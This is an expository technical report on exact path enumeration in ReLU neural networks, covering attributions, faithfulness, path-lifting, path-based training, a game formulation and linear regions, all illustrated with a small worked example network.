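# Exact Path Enumeration in Small ReLU Networks and Where It Stops Scaling

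## ReLU networks and what an exact explanation is

Exact path enumeration accounts for a neural network's output by listing every route from the inputs to the output and calculating how much each route adds. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which are very common in machine learning. In these networks, the contributions of all the routes and a few built-in constants add up exactly to the output. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of why trained networks produce the outputs they do. Its main difficulty is the number of routes, which multiplies with every layer.

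### How a ReLU network computes

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes the inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs. Each layer is made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called its bias. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input.

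If units only computed weighted sums, a network with many layers would be equivalent to one layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A nonlinear step after each hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) prevents this. The ReLU is about the simplest such step. It returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so a unit whose weighted sum is 3 sends 3 to the next layer, and a unit whose sum is −4 sends 0.

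ReLU(z) equals z times a gate, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This makes exact path methods possible, because once the gates are known, the network computes its output using only multiplication and addition. Unlike a weight, a gate depends on the input. The list of all the network's gates for a given input is its activation pattern.

Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, illustrate their method on a network small enough to check by hand:

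```
h1 = x2 − x1
h2 = x1 + x2 − 4
g  = ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2) + 2
y  = ReLU(g) − 1
```

The network has two inputs, a first hidden layer with two units, a second with one, and an output y with no ReLU. Here h1, h2 and g are the hidden units' weighted sums before the ReLU acts on them. h1 has weights −1 and 1 and a bias of zero, h2 has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −4, and the biases of g and y are 2 and −1.

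A forward pass calculates these values in order, from the inputs to the output. At the input (1, 4), h1 is 4 − 1 = 3 and h2 is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1. Both are positive, so they pass through unchanged, and g is 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. This is also positive, so y is 4 − 1 = 3. The table shows this calculation alongside the one at (0, 0).

| | Value at (1, 4) | Gate | Value at (0, 0) | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
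| h2 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| g | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 3 | none | 1 | none |

### Attributions and where they come from

Every step of this calculation is visible, as it would be in a network with millions of weights, but a person still needs a shorter account of which parts of the input mattered. This account is usually an attribution, which gives each input a number for its share of the result. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attributions relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever needs explaining. For image networks, they suggest a black image. With (0, 0) as the baseline for the small network, an attribution explains why y is 3 instead of 1 by dividing the change of 2 between the two inputs.

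If the baseline is instead (0, 4), where y is 5, the change to explain is −2, and x1 must account for all of it because x2 does not change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar case with the function x1 times x2 and conclude that each of the conflicting attributions is valid for its own comparison.

Some methods obtain these numbers from a simpler model that imitates the network near the input and that a person can read directly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best known of these methods, LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model with few nonzero coefficients to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the input. The coefficients are the attribution. Because LIME needs only the network's outputs, it works on any classifier.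 Its attributions also depend on which copies it happens to draw, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, rearrange the network's own arithmetic instead. Their method, OpenBox, turns a network into a mathematically equivalent set of linear classifiers and takes the explanation from the one that applies to the input at hand. For the small network at (1, 4) this takes one line. All three gates are 1, so the ReLUs drop out:

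y = (x2 − x1) − (x1 + x2 − 4) + 2 − 1 = 5 − 2x1

The input x2 enters twice with opposite signs and cancels out. A linear model fitted by ordinary least squares could recover the same formula if every altered copy of the input lay within about 0.7 of (1, 4), where no gate changes. Copies from further away would include inputs where h2 is off. The fitted slopes would then mix several formulas and generally match none of them.

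### Exact, complete, faithful

An explanation is exact if it reproduces the network's value with no error. The formula 5 − 2x1 is exact at (1, 4) and at every other input with the same gates. A LIME model may come close to the network's value but usually isn't exact.

Completeness requires the parts of an explanation to add up exactly to the quantity explained. Sundararajan et al. describe it as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", and it requires little more than that. For the small network with baseline (0, 0), any two numbers that sum to 2 form a complete attribution, including (1, 1) and (−50, 52).

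An explanation can have one of these properties without the other. The slopes in the formula above, −2 for x1 and 0 for x2, are exactly right. But multiplying them by the distances the inputs moved from the baseline, 1 and 4, gives a total of −2, although the output rose by 2. Lim and colleagues' explanation of (1, 4) is also incomplete, in this case deliberately. They keep the contribution through h1, which is 3, and omit the contribution through h2, which is −1, because the two support opposite classifications and their sum would mix evidence for both. Both numbers are taken directly from the network, but adding the remaining constants, 2 and −1, to the 3 they keep gives 4, while the output is 3.

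Faithfulness is harder to define. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Nobody has an independent record of a network's reasoning to check an explanation against, so researchers check it against the network's behaviour instead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For ReLU networks, a workable definition of faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network does, including when someone changes parts of the network or its input.

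That definition doesn't specify which input changes count, and the choice affects whether an explanation is judged faithful. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), the faithfulness measures for attributions differ mainly in how they perturb the input. In the small network, resetting x2 from 4 to its baseline value of 0 lowers the output from 3 to 1, but raising x2 from 4 to 4.5 leaves the output at 3. An attribution assigns x2 only one number, which cannot represent both results. Sarpong and Commey list several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the matter as an open validation problem.

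An explanation can be exact or complete without being faithful. The complete attribution (1, 1) gives x1 a positive contribution, but raising x1 from 1 to 1.5 lowers the output to 2, and resetting x1 to 0 raises it to 5, so x1's attribution has the wrong sign on both tests. The exact formula fails when x2 drops to 0 while x1 stays at 1. It still gives 3, but the network's output is 1 because the gates of h1 and h2 have both closed.

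*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of more principled methods cannot be relied on to avoid the mistakes an even split makes. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of separate one-input functions, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. Two of the most widely used methods meet both conditions: integrated gradients, which averages the network's slopes between baseline and input, and SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory.

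Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule using only the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing about whether raising a certain input feature would raise the output. Their proof requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions, a condition that ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy. Under those conditions, some pairs of models have identical attributions but behave in opposite ways near the input.

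This is a worst-case result over all the models in the class, though the same paper also reports failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets. The result concerns attributions that give one number per input, and a full list of routes holds far more numbers. Part of the paper's explanation is that attributions must add up to a total that has little to do with local behaviour, as the small network shows. Near (1, 4), raising x1 lowers the output and changing x2 has no effect. No complete attribution relative to (0, 0) can match this pattern, because its values must sum to 2, and a negative number and a zero cannot. For the same reason, checking that an attribution adds up is poor evidence in its favour. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with completeness built in pass such a check trivially.

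### Three things called a path

The word "path" has three meanings in this literature. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them in one paragraph.

The first is a route through the network. *GLAI* (2025), a paper on faster training, writes this route as a list of positions: an input coordinate, one hidden unit in each layer, and an output. From here on, a network path is a route from an input or a bias to the output through one unit in each later layer. A network path that starts at a bias is a bias path. In the small network, x1 → h1 → g → y is a network path. Lim and colleagues use "path" more loosely, for any connected set of hidden units, including several in the same layer.

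In work on integrated gradients, a path is a curve through input space, usually the straight line from the baseline to the input, and does not pass through the network's units. This report calls that straight line the integration line, not a path.

Engineers who verify networks use the word "path" in yet another way. They want to prove that no input within some range can lead to a forbidden output, so their tools pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once. Wherever a ReLU would be on for some of those inputs and off for others, the tool splits the set and follows both cases. They call each resulting sequence of on and off cases a path and the procedure path enumeration, which can cause confusion. A network with N ReLU units has at most 2^N such sequences. The small network has three units, so it has at most eight, compared with four network paths that start at an input and one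 integration line from (0, 0) to (1, 4).

The paths of the small network can be written out on half a page. Liu and colleagues tested their method on networks with 784 inputs and up to twelve hidden layers of 128 units each. The largest has about 10^28 paths, which would take hundreds of billions of years to list at a billion paths a second. Their algorithm searches only for the strongest ones. Some facts about paths can be computed without listing them. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) counts a network's paths by setting every parameter to one. The product along each path is then one, so the sum of the products is the number of paths.

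Other facts do depend on individual paths. In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a unit that was active on images of a 3 but had almost no net effect on the network's score for "3". This small net effect could have meant that the paths leading on from the unit were each weak, or that they were strong but opposed. Examining all 16,384 paths individually showed that they were strong and cancelled out.

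Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and they doubt that a strictly faithful one will ever be found. A full list of path contributions for one input gives the output exactly, but even 16,384 numbers are too many to read one by one, and a selection short enough to read leaves information out. The remaining questions are what the full list establishes about a network that a calculation taking less compute does not, and at what network size people can no longer compute the list or make sense of it.

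## Writing the output as a sum over paths

The path formula follows from the identity ReLU(z) = gate × z by ordinary algebra. In the small network, write G1, G2 and Gg for the gates of h1, h2 and g. Replacing each ReLU by its gate times its weighted sum gives:

```
g = G1·h1 − G2·h2 + 2
y = Gg·g − 1
```

Substituting the formulas for h1 and h2 into g, and then g into y, puts the whole network on one line:

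```
y = Gg·[ G1·(x2 − x1) − G2·(x1 + x2 − 4) + 2 ] − 1
```

Multiplying out the brackets leaves seven terms:

```
y = − Gg·G1·x1 + Gg·G1·x2 − Gg·G2·x1 − Gg·G2·x2 + 4·Gg·G2 + 2·Gg − 1
```

Each of these is a path term, the product of the input or bias at the start of a network path and every weight and gate along it. The table lists the path terms at (1, 4), where all three gates are 1. It includes the path from the bias of h1, which is missing from the line above because that bias is zero.

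| Path | Starting value | Product of weights | Path term |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → g → y | 1 | (−1)·1·1 = −1 | −1 |
| x2 → h1 → g → y | 4 | 1·1·1 = 1 | +4 |
| x1 → h2 → g → y | 1 | 1·(−1)·1 = −1 | −1 |
| x2 → h2 → g → y | 4 | 1·(−1)·1 = −1 | −4 |
| bias of h1 → g → y | 0 | 1·1 = 1 | 0 |
| bias of h2 → g → y | −4 | (−1)·1 = −1 | +4 |
| bias of g → y | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| output bias | −1 | none | −1 |
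| **Total** | | | **3** |

The two paths from x2 contribute +4 and −4, so x2 does not appear in the formula 5 − 2x1. At (0, 0), where h1 and h2 are off, only the bias of g and the output bias remain, and their sum, 2 − 1, is the correct output of 1.

### The general formula

The same steps work for any number of layers. Lim and colleagues write out the full expansion, which in compact form is:

```
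y(x) =   Σ  x_i · W(p) · A(p, x)     over paths p that start at an input x_i
       + Σ  b_u · W(p) · A(p, x)     over paths p that start at the bias b_u of a hidden unit u
       + b_out
```

W(p) is the product of the weights along path p and does not depend on the input. A(p, x) is the product of the gates along p when the network's input is x. It is 1 if every hidden unit on the path is on, which makes p an active path, and 0 otherwise. A bias path includes the gate of the unit it starts from, because a unit adds its bias before applying the ReLU. Bias paths start at every hidden layer, and those from the last hidden layer cross only one weight. The output bias b_out passes through no weights or gates. A network with several outputs has one such sum for each output.

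*GLAI* proves the formula with matrices. Let W0, W1, …, WN be the weight matrices of a network with N hidden layers, and let D1, …, DN be diagonal matrices with each layer's gates on the diagonal. Without biases, the output is

```
y = WN · DN · … · W1 · D1 · W0 · x
```

Expanding this product entry by entry gives one term per path, where a path is a choice of one input and one unit in each hidden layer. A forward pass evaluates the same product from right to left, one layer at a time, so it gets the total without computing the separate terms.

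To include biases, *GLAI* adds to each layer an extra unit whose value is always 1, so that a bias becomes an ordinary weight on a connection from that unit. Other papers omit biases to shorten the notation, but a calculation must include them. At (1, 4), the four input paths add up to −2 and the bias paths add 5, which gives the output of 3. At (0, 0), every input path contributes zero, so the whole output comes from biases.

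Removing the biases from the network itself gives yet another answer, because biases also help set the gates. Without them, h2 at (1, 4) would be 5 instead of 1, g would be 3 − 5 = −2, and the output would be 0.

### Why the formula is not linear

The gates in the formula depend on the inputs, so the output is not a linear function of them. The gate of g, for example, depends on every path upstream of it, which is every row of the table except the output bias. A path term can therefore change even when its starting value and weights stay the same.

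This explains the earlier case in which x2 drops from 4 to 0 and both h1 and h2 switch off. The two terms that start at x2 go to zero, which does not change the total. The closed gates also remove the two −1 terms that start at x1 and the +4 term from the bias of h2, so the output falls by 2 entirely because of paths that do not start at x2.

Raising x1 has a similar effect further along. When x2 is 4 and x1 is 3, the terms upstream of g are −3, +4, −3, −4, 0, +4 and +2. These add up to zero, so the gate of g closes. For any larger x1, only the output bias of −1 is left.

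### Rescaling and path-lifting

The weight products are the part of the formula that does not depend on the input. They also stay the same under some changes to the weights. Suppose someone doubles the incoming weights and the bias of h2 and halves its outgoing weight:

```
h2 = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 8
g  = ReLU(h1) − ½·ReLU(h2) + 2
```

The path from x1 through h2 still has the weight product 2 × (−½) × 1 = −1, and the bias path from h2 still gives −8 × (−½) = 4. The factors 2 and ½ always cancel because every path through a unit includes exactly one outgoing weight and either one incoming weight or the unit's bias. The gate doesn't change, because doubling a number does not change its sign. The rescaled network therefore gives the same output for every input, and this holds for any positive factor and any hidden unit.

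Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, collect the products into a vector with one entry per path. Each entry is the product of the weights along the path, multiplied by the bias if the path starts at one. Later papers call this vector the path-lifting. For the small network, in the order of the table, it is (−1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 4, 2, −1), and every rescaled version of the network has the same path-lifting.

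Stock and Gribonval prove that the path-lifting and the signs of the weights together determine all the weights and biases up to rescaling, provided every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. The signs are necessary because multiplying both h1 and its outgoing weight by −1 leaves all the products unchanged but can change the output. At (1, 4), h1 becomes −3 and its gate closes, so g is −1 + 2 = 1 and the output is 0 instead of 3.

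Recovering the parameters from the network's outputs alone is harder. Stock and Gribonval point out that two networks with one input and two hidden units compute exactly the same function:

```
ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1)   =   ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1
```

Their output biases are 0 and −1, so rescaling or reordering units cannot turn one into the other, and their path-lifting vectors also differ. A list of path terms therefore describes a particular set of weights, not just the function they compute.

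For networks with one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval find exactly when outputs on some bounded set of inputs are enough to recover the parameters, up to rescaling and the order of the units. The two conditions are that no two hidden units have proportional incoming weights and biases, and that no group of hidden units has weight products that add up to zero between every input and every output. The example above fails the second condition, since its two weight products are −1 and 1. With two hidden layers, avoiding proportional units no longer guarantees recovery, even among nearby parameter values, and Stock and Gribonval leave a full characterisation of deeper networks open.

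### Training and comparing networks by their paths

*Path-conditioned training* uses the fact that, within a suitable region of parameter values, the loss (a measure of the network's error on its training data) depends on the weights and biases only through the path-lifting. Rescaled versions of a network therefore have the same loss, but gradient descent, the usual training method, can change them in very different ways. It adjusts each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, and rescaling alters those slopes.

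The paper illustrates this with a network that has a single hidden unit, f(x) = u·ReLU(v·x + w), and two path products, uv and uw. A small training step changes the products at rates set by a matrix called the path kernel:

```
| u² + v²    v·w     |
| v·w        u² + w² |
```

With u = 1, v = 1 and w = 0, the diagonal entries are 2 and 1, so the products uv and uw change at similar rates during training. Multiplying v and w by 10 and dividing u by 10 leaves the function unchanged but changes the entries to 100.01 and 0.01. If the loss is equally steep in both products, uv now changes about 10,000 times as fast as uw.

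Several training methods try to remove this dependence on scale. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes an early one, Path-SGD, which Neyshabur and colleagues introduced in 2015. Path-SGD limits how much each training step changes the path products, whereas ordinary gradient descent limits how much it changes the weights.

*G-SGD* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) trains the path products directly. It does not need all of them, because many can be calculated from others. If a hidden unit has incoming weights a and b and outgoing weights c and d, then bd = (ad × bc) / ac, so three of its four products determine the fourth. Meng and colleagues prove that, ignoring biases, a network with m weights and H hidden units has only m − H independent path products. Their method beat ordinary stochastic gradient descent on standard image datasets. Its advantage grew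 with the ratio of hidden units to weights, as expected if rescaling slows ordinary training.

*Path-conditioned training* first rescales the network so that its path kernel is as close as possible to the identity matrix, then trains it with ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network rescaled once before training needed only two-thirds as many passes through the data to reach the same accuracy as one that wasn't rescaled.

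Path products also limit how much two networks can differ. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *Path-metrics, pruning, and generalization*, compare two sets of parameters for the same architecture, with no weight or bias positive in one set and negative in the other. They prove that the outputs for an input x differ by at most

```
max(1, largest absolute input value) × (sum of absolute differences between the path products)
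```

The sum is a distance based on the path-norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of the path-lifting. When one network is a pruned version of the other, this distance can be computed without listing paths. The result covers networks with pooling and skip connections, but not the attention layers of language models.

The bound can be loose. Deleting the connection from h2 to g in the small network changes three path products from −1, −1 and 4 to zero, so the absolute changes sum to 6. The largest input at (1, 4) is 4, so the bound is 24. The output changes by only 1, from 3 to 4, because the deleted terms are −1, −4 and +4, which mostly cancel. The bound doesn't account for this cancellation because it uses absolute values.

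Gonon and colleagues use the same distance to choose which weights to prune. The standard method removes the smallest weights, so rescaling a unit changes which weights are removed, even though the network still computes the same function. Pruning by path products avoids this. For ResNet image networks trained on the large ImageNet dataset, it matched the standard method's accuracy.

### Separating the gates from the weights

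Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, separate the part of each path term that varies with the input from the part that does not. The neural path feature is a vector that lists each path's input value times its gates, and the neural path value is a vector that lists each path's product of weights. The dot product of the two vectors is the output of a network without biases. For the four input paths of the small network at (1, 4), the feature is (1, 4, 1, 4) and the value is (−1, 1, −1, −1), so the dot product is −2, the total of the input paths.

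Lakshminarayanan and Singh's neural path kernel measures how similarly the network processes two inputs. It is the sum of the products of matching entries in their features. At (0, 3), h2 is off and h1 and g are on, so the feature is (0, 3, 0, 0). The kernel between (0, 3) and (1, 4) is 4 × 3 = 12.

In a fully connected network, the kernel equals the dot product of the two input vectors (here 1 × 0 + 4 × 3 = 12) times the number of paths from each input unit that are active for both vectors (here one, through h1). That number is the product of the counts, in each layer, of units that are on for both vectors.

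Lakshminarayanan and Singh consider a network whose gates stay fixed while its weights train from a random start. They prove that, as the layers become infinitely wide, training becomes equivalent to a standard kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. The neural path kernel measures this similarity, so the method's information about the inputs comes only from the raw inputs and the gates.

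To test how much the gates matter in networks of ordinary size, they used two networks with identical layouts. One supplied the gates and the other supplied the weights. They trained the weights with either random gates or gates copied from a network that had already been trained. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, give the results on CIFAR-10:

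| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New weights, fixed random gates | 67.09% |
| Kernel method for an infinitely wide ordinary network | 77.43% |
| New weights, fixed gates from a trained network | 79.68% |
| Ordinary network | 80.32% |

New weights trained with gates copied from a trained network came within a percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary training. Networks with gates copied from early in training did worse than the infinitely wide network, and those with gates from later in training did better. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that a ReLU network stores almost all the information it learns in its gates.

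That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The new weights were trained on the labelled images, so the result shows that good weights are easy to relearn when the gates are good, not that the weights hold little information. Even with random gates, the new weights reached 67% accuracy, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

In the 2021 paper, Lakshminarayanan and Singh fed the weight network a constant 1 instead of the image, so that information about the image could reach it only through the gates. They also shuffled the order in which the layers of gates were applied. Neither change reduced accuracy much. The order may matter so little because the number of shared active paths in the kernel is a product of one count per layer, which is the same in any order.

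*GLAI* turns the separation into a training method, GreenLightningAI, which relies on evidence that gates settle earlier in training than weights do. The method trains a smaller network briefly, freezes its gates, and rewrites the network as a sum over paths. It then discards the paths that contribute least on the training data and trains one independent weight for each remaining path.

This last step changes the model. In the small network, the paths from x1 and x2 through h1 share the weight from h1 to g, so changing that weight affects both paths. In GreenLightningAI, each path has its own weight. The sum over paths is still exact, but it now defines a new model that can represent functions the original network could not.

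In six tests on image and text tasks, GreenLightningAI trained on average 1.92 times as fast as the ordinary networks it replaced. On photographs of pet breeds, it trained 2.54 times as fast and reached 90.75% accuracy, compared with 88.05% for the ordinary network. On a news classification task with few examples, it was slightly slower and less accurate, though results there varied widely between runs.

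It is unclear how much of the gain comes from paths. On the pet photographs, a linear model with no hidden layer reached 90.57%. Across all six tasks, GreenLightningAI's advantages over linear models in speed and performance both fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The ordinary networks also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), which may explain some of the difference in speed.

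In all six tests, the method replaced a network that had one hidden layer and sat on top of a much larger frozen network. For a network with four hidden layers of 128 units each, *GLAI* estimates that the method could keep only about 4 in every 100,000 paths if it were to match the original network's size.

### A path formula from a game

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), in *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum Turn-Based Games*, derive a different exact sum over paths. They show that a ReLU network's output equals the average total payment in a game between two players, Max and Min, when both play optimally. Max tries to make the payment large and Min tries to make it small.

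The game runs backwards from the output to the inputs, starting with Max. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop, ending the game with the current total, or continue. Continuing adds the unit's bias to the total on Max's turn and subtracts it on Min's. A random draw then picks a unit or input from the previous layer, with probability proportional to the absolute value of the connecting weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the other player.

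Each time the game leaves a unit, all later payments are multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of that unit's incoming weights. This compensates for having turned the weights into probabilities. When the game reaches an input, the input's value is added if it is Max's turn and subtracted if it is Min's.

In this version the output unit also has a ReLU, so for the small network the game gives ReLU(g), and the output bias of −1 has to be added afterwards. The absolute weights into each of g, h1 and h2 add up to 2. Each random draw is therefore an even choice, payments at h1 and h2 count double, and payments at the inputs count four times. At (1, 4) both players always continue, and there are four equally likely routes:

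| Route | Total payment | Payment × probability | Path term for the same route |
|---|---|---|---|
| g → h1 → x1 | 2 + 0 − 4 = −2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| g → h1 → x2 | 2 + 0 + 16 = 18 | +4.5 | +4 |
| g → h2 → x1 | 2 + 8 − 4 = 6 | +1.5 | −1 |
| g → h2 → x2 | 2 + 8 − 16 = −6 | −1.5 | −4 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **−2** |

The total of 4 is ReLU(g), and subtracting 1 gives the output of 3. The path terms in the last column sum to −2 because the formula derived earlier lists the biases separately, while the game divides each bias among the routes that pass through its unit. The route from x1 through h2 therefore has a positive contribution in the game but a negative path term, and the two routes from x2 add up to +3 in the game, although their path terms cancel. Both sums are exact, so exactness alone is not enough to determine whether a given route raised or lowered the output.

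The two formulas also treat closed gates differently. In the sum over paths, a closed gate sets the whole path term to zero, whereas in the game the player stops at that unit and the biases collected on the way there still count.

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos give equations for the value of the game which imply that both players continue exactly when the unit is on. But they describe Min's best strategy as the opposite of Max's, so that Min would stop wherever Max would continue. In the small network, having Min stop at h2 would give a total of 5 instead of the correct 4.

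The game is useful for bounding the output. Because Max and Min have separate versions of each unit, all the multipliers between layers become positive, and raising a payment never lowers the value of the game. Bounds on the inputs therefore give bounds on the output. If x1 is between 0 and 1 and x2 is between 3 and 4, this method puts the small network's output between 2 and 5, while the true range is 3 to 5. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos note that the method coincides with an existing technique that tracks an interval for every unit, and that such intervals are generally coarse.

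## How paths relate to linear regions

Fixing the gates fixes the set of active paths, so the path formula reduces to an affine function of the inputs (a linear function plus a constant). All inputs with the same activation pattern share this function and together form an activation region.

The coefficient of an input is the sum of the weight products of the active paths that start at that input. At (1, 4), the formula is 5 − 2x1, so these sums are −2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

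### The regions of the small network

Three gates could form eight patterns, but only six occur. When h2 is off, g equals ReLU(h1) + 2, which is at least 2, so h2 and g are never off together. The table shows the six patterns and how many of the eight paths listed earlier are active in each.

| Gates of h1, h2, g | Where the pattern occurs | Active paths | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | x2 ≤ x1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | 2 | 1 |
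| 1, 0, 1 | x2 > x1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | 5 | x2 − x1 + 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | x2 ≤ x1 and 4 < x1 + x2 < 6 | 5 | 5 − x1 − x2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | x2 > x1, x1 + x2 > 4 and x1 < 3 | 8 | 5 − 2x1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | x2 ≤ x1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | x2 > x1 and x1 ≥ 3 | 1 | −1 |

The last two activation regions touch along the line x1 = x2, and the output is −1 in both, so they form a single linear region, a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine function. The network therefore has six activation regions but five linear regions. Other papers count linear regions differently, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* compares the many definitions in use and finds that they are not equivalent.

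In those last two patterns, the only active path is the output bias. Activation regions can also merge when their active paths differ. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so it has one linear region even though positive and negative inputs activate different units.

Two networks can compute the same affine map on a linear region and differ even more in their active paths. Stock and Gribonval's two equivalent networks, ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1, both output zero between 0 and 1. In the first network, both units are off there, so no path is active. In the second, both units are on, and their contributions of x and 1 − x sum to 1, which the output bias of −1 cancels.

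### Regions as polytopes

An activation region has flat sides. With the gates set as they are at (1, 4), each unit's weighted sum is an affine function of the inputs, so three linear inequalities define the region:

```
h1 is on:   x2 − x1 > 0
h2 is on:   x1 + x2 − 4 > 0
g is on:    6 − 2·x1 > 0
```

Chu and colleagues prove that every activation region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Some of the inequalities that define a region may be redundant. In the second row of the table, for instance, g is on when x2 − x1 + 2 > 0, which already follows from x2 > x1. OpenBox removes such inequalities and uses the rest to explain why an input belongs to its region. This supplements the affine map, which explains the output within the region.

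The second part matters at (1, 4), where x2 is missing from the map but appears in two of the three inequalities. Changing x2 therefore affects the output only if it moves the point out of the region. Resetting x2 to 0 did this in the earlier test, so the output changed even though x2's coefficient is zero.

The inequalities also show how far an input can move before the map stops applying. The nearest boundary to (1, 4) is where h2 switches off, about 0.7 away. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, measured such distances for networks trained to classify iris flowers from four measurements. With one hidden layer, 8 of the 30 test flowers were more than 0.5 from any boundary, where the unit is one standard deviation of a measurement, compared with only 2 with three hidden layers.

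The figure for three layers is rough because Barua and colleagues divide a unit's weighted sum by the length of its incoming weight vector, which gives the distance to the unit's boundary in input space only for the first hidden layer. For g at (1, 4), the formula gives about 2.8, but the distance to the boundary x1 = 3 is actually 2.

### Many paths, many regions, or both

The number of paths and the number of regions can both become enormous, but for different reasons. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units has only d × n paths from inputs. Its regions are harder to bound. If there are two inputs, each unit's boundary is a straight line. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier ones, which cut it into at most k pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The same argument with more inputs gives

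```
maximum number of regions = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)
```

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For two units and two inputs the maximum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and h1 and h2 do divide the plane into four parts.

A network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden units has 100,352 paths from inputs and up to 2^128 regions, or about 3 × 10^38. A network can also have far more paths than regions. If all the weights and biases in Liu and colleagues' twelve-layer network were positive, every gate would be on for every image, because pixel brightness is never negative. All of its roughly 10^28 paths would be active, but all images would lie in one region, so 784 coefficients and a constant would give the network's output for every image.

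In deeper networks, each layer can divide the regions left by the layers before it, so multiplying the single-layer maximums gives an upper bound on the number of regions for the whole network. For the small network, this bound is 4 × 2 = 8, while six activation regions occur. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (Villani and Schoots, 2023) cites a series of progressively tighter bounds published between 2014 and 2022.

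Some deep networks have exponentially many regions. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy doubles the number of rises and falls. Ten copies in a row use 20 hidden units and have 1,024 linear regions between 0 and 1, while a single hidden layer of 20 units on one input has at most 21.

### Finding the map for one input

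Finding the affine map at one input doesn't require enumerating paths or regions. Sudjianto and colleagues introduced unwrapping in 2020, which multiplies the network's weight matrices together with its gates in between. This is the matrix product behind the path formula, evaluated one layer at a time. Villani and McBurney (2023) restate it in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*. For one output of the twelve-layer network above, working back from the output side takes about 280,000 multiplications and gives coefficients that sum over 10^28 paths.

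Villani and McBurney extend the formula to networks that process graphs, which include convolutional and recurrent networks as special cases. The formula does not extend to layers that multiply two outputs, as in long short-term memory networks. Within one activation pattern, such a layer computes products of inputs, so the result is a polynomial instead of an affine map. Villani and McBurney also use the region maps to calculate Shapley values, which a later section covers.

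Re3, the method of Barua and colleagues, computes this map for each input in a dataset and records which units are on. Because it uses no random sampling, it gave identical feature rankings in 50 repeated runs, while those of LIME and SHAP varied. Repeatability is an advantage, but any deterministic calculation would have it, so it is not evidence that Re3's rankings are more faithful.

### Collecting regions from data

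OpenBox and several later methods combine these maps into a larger model. OpenBox computes the activation pattern of each training example and stores an affine map and a polytope for each new pattern. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, regardless of how many regions the network has.

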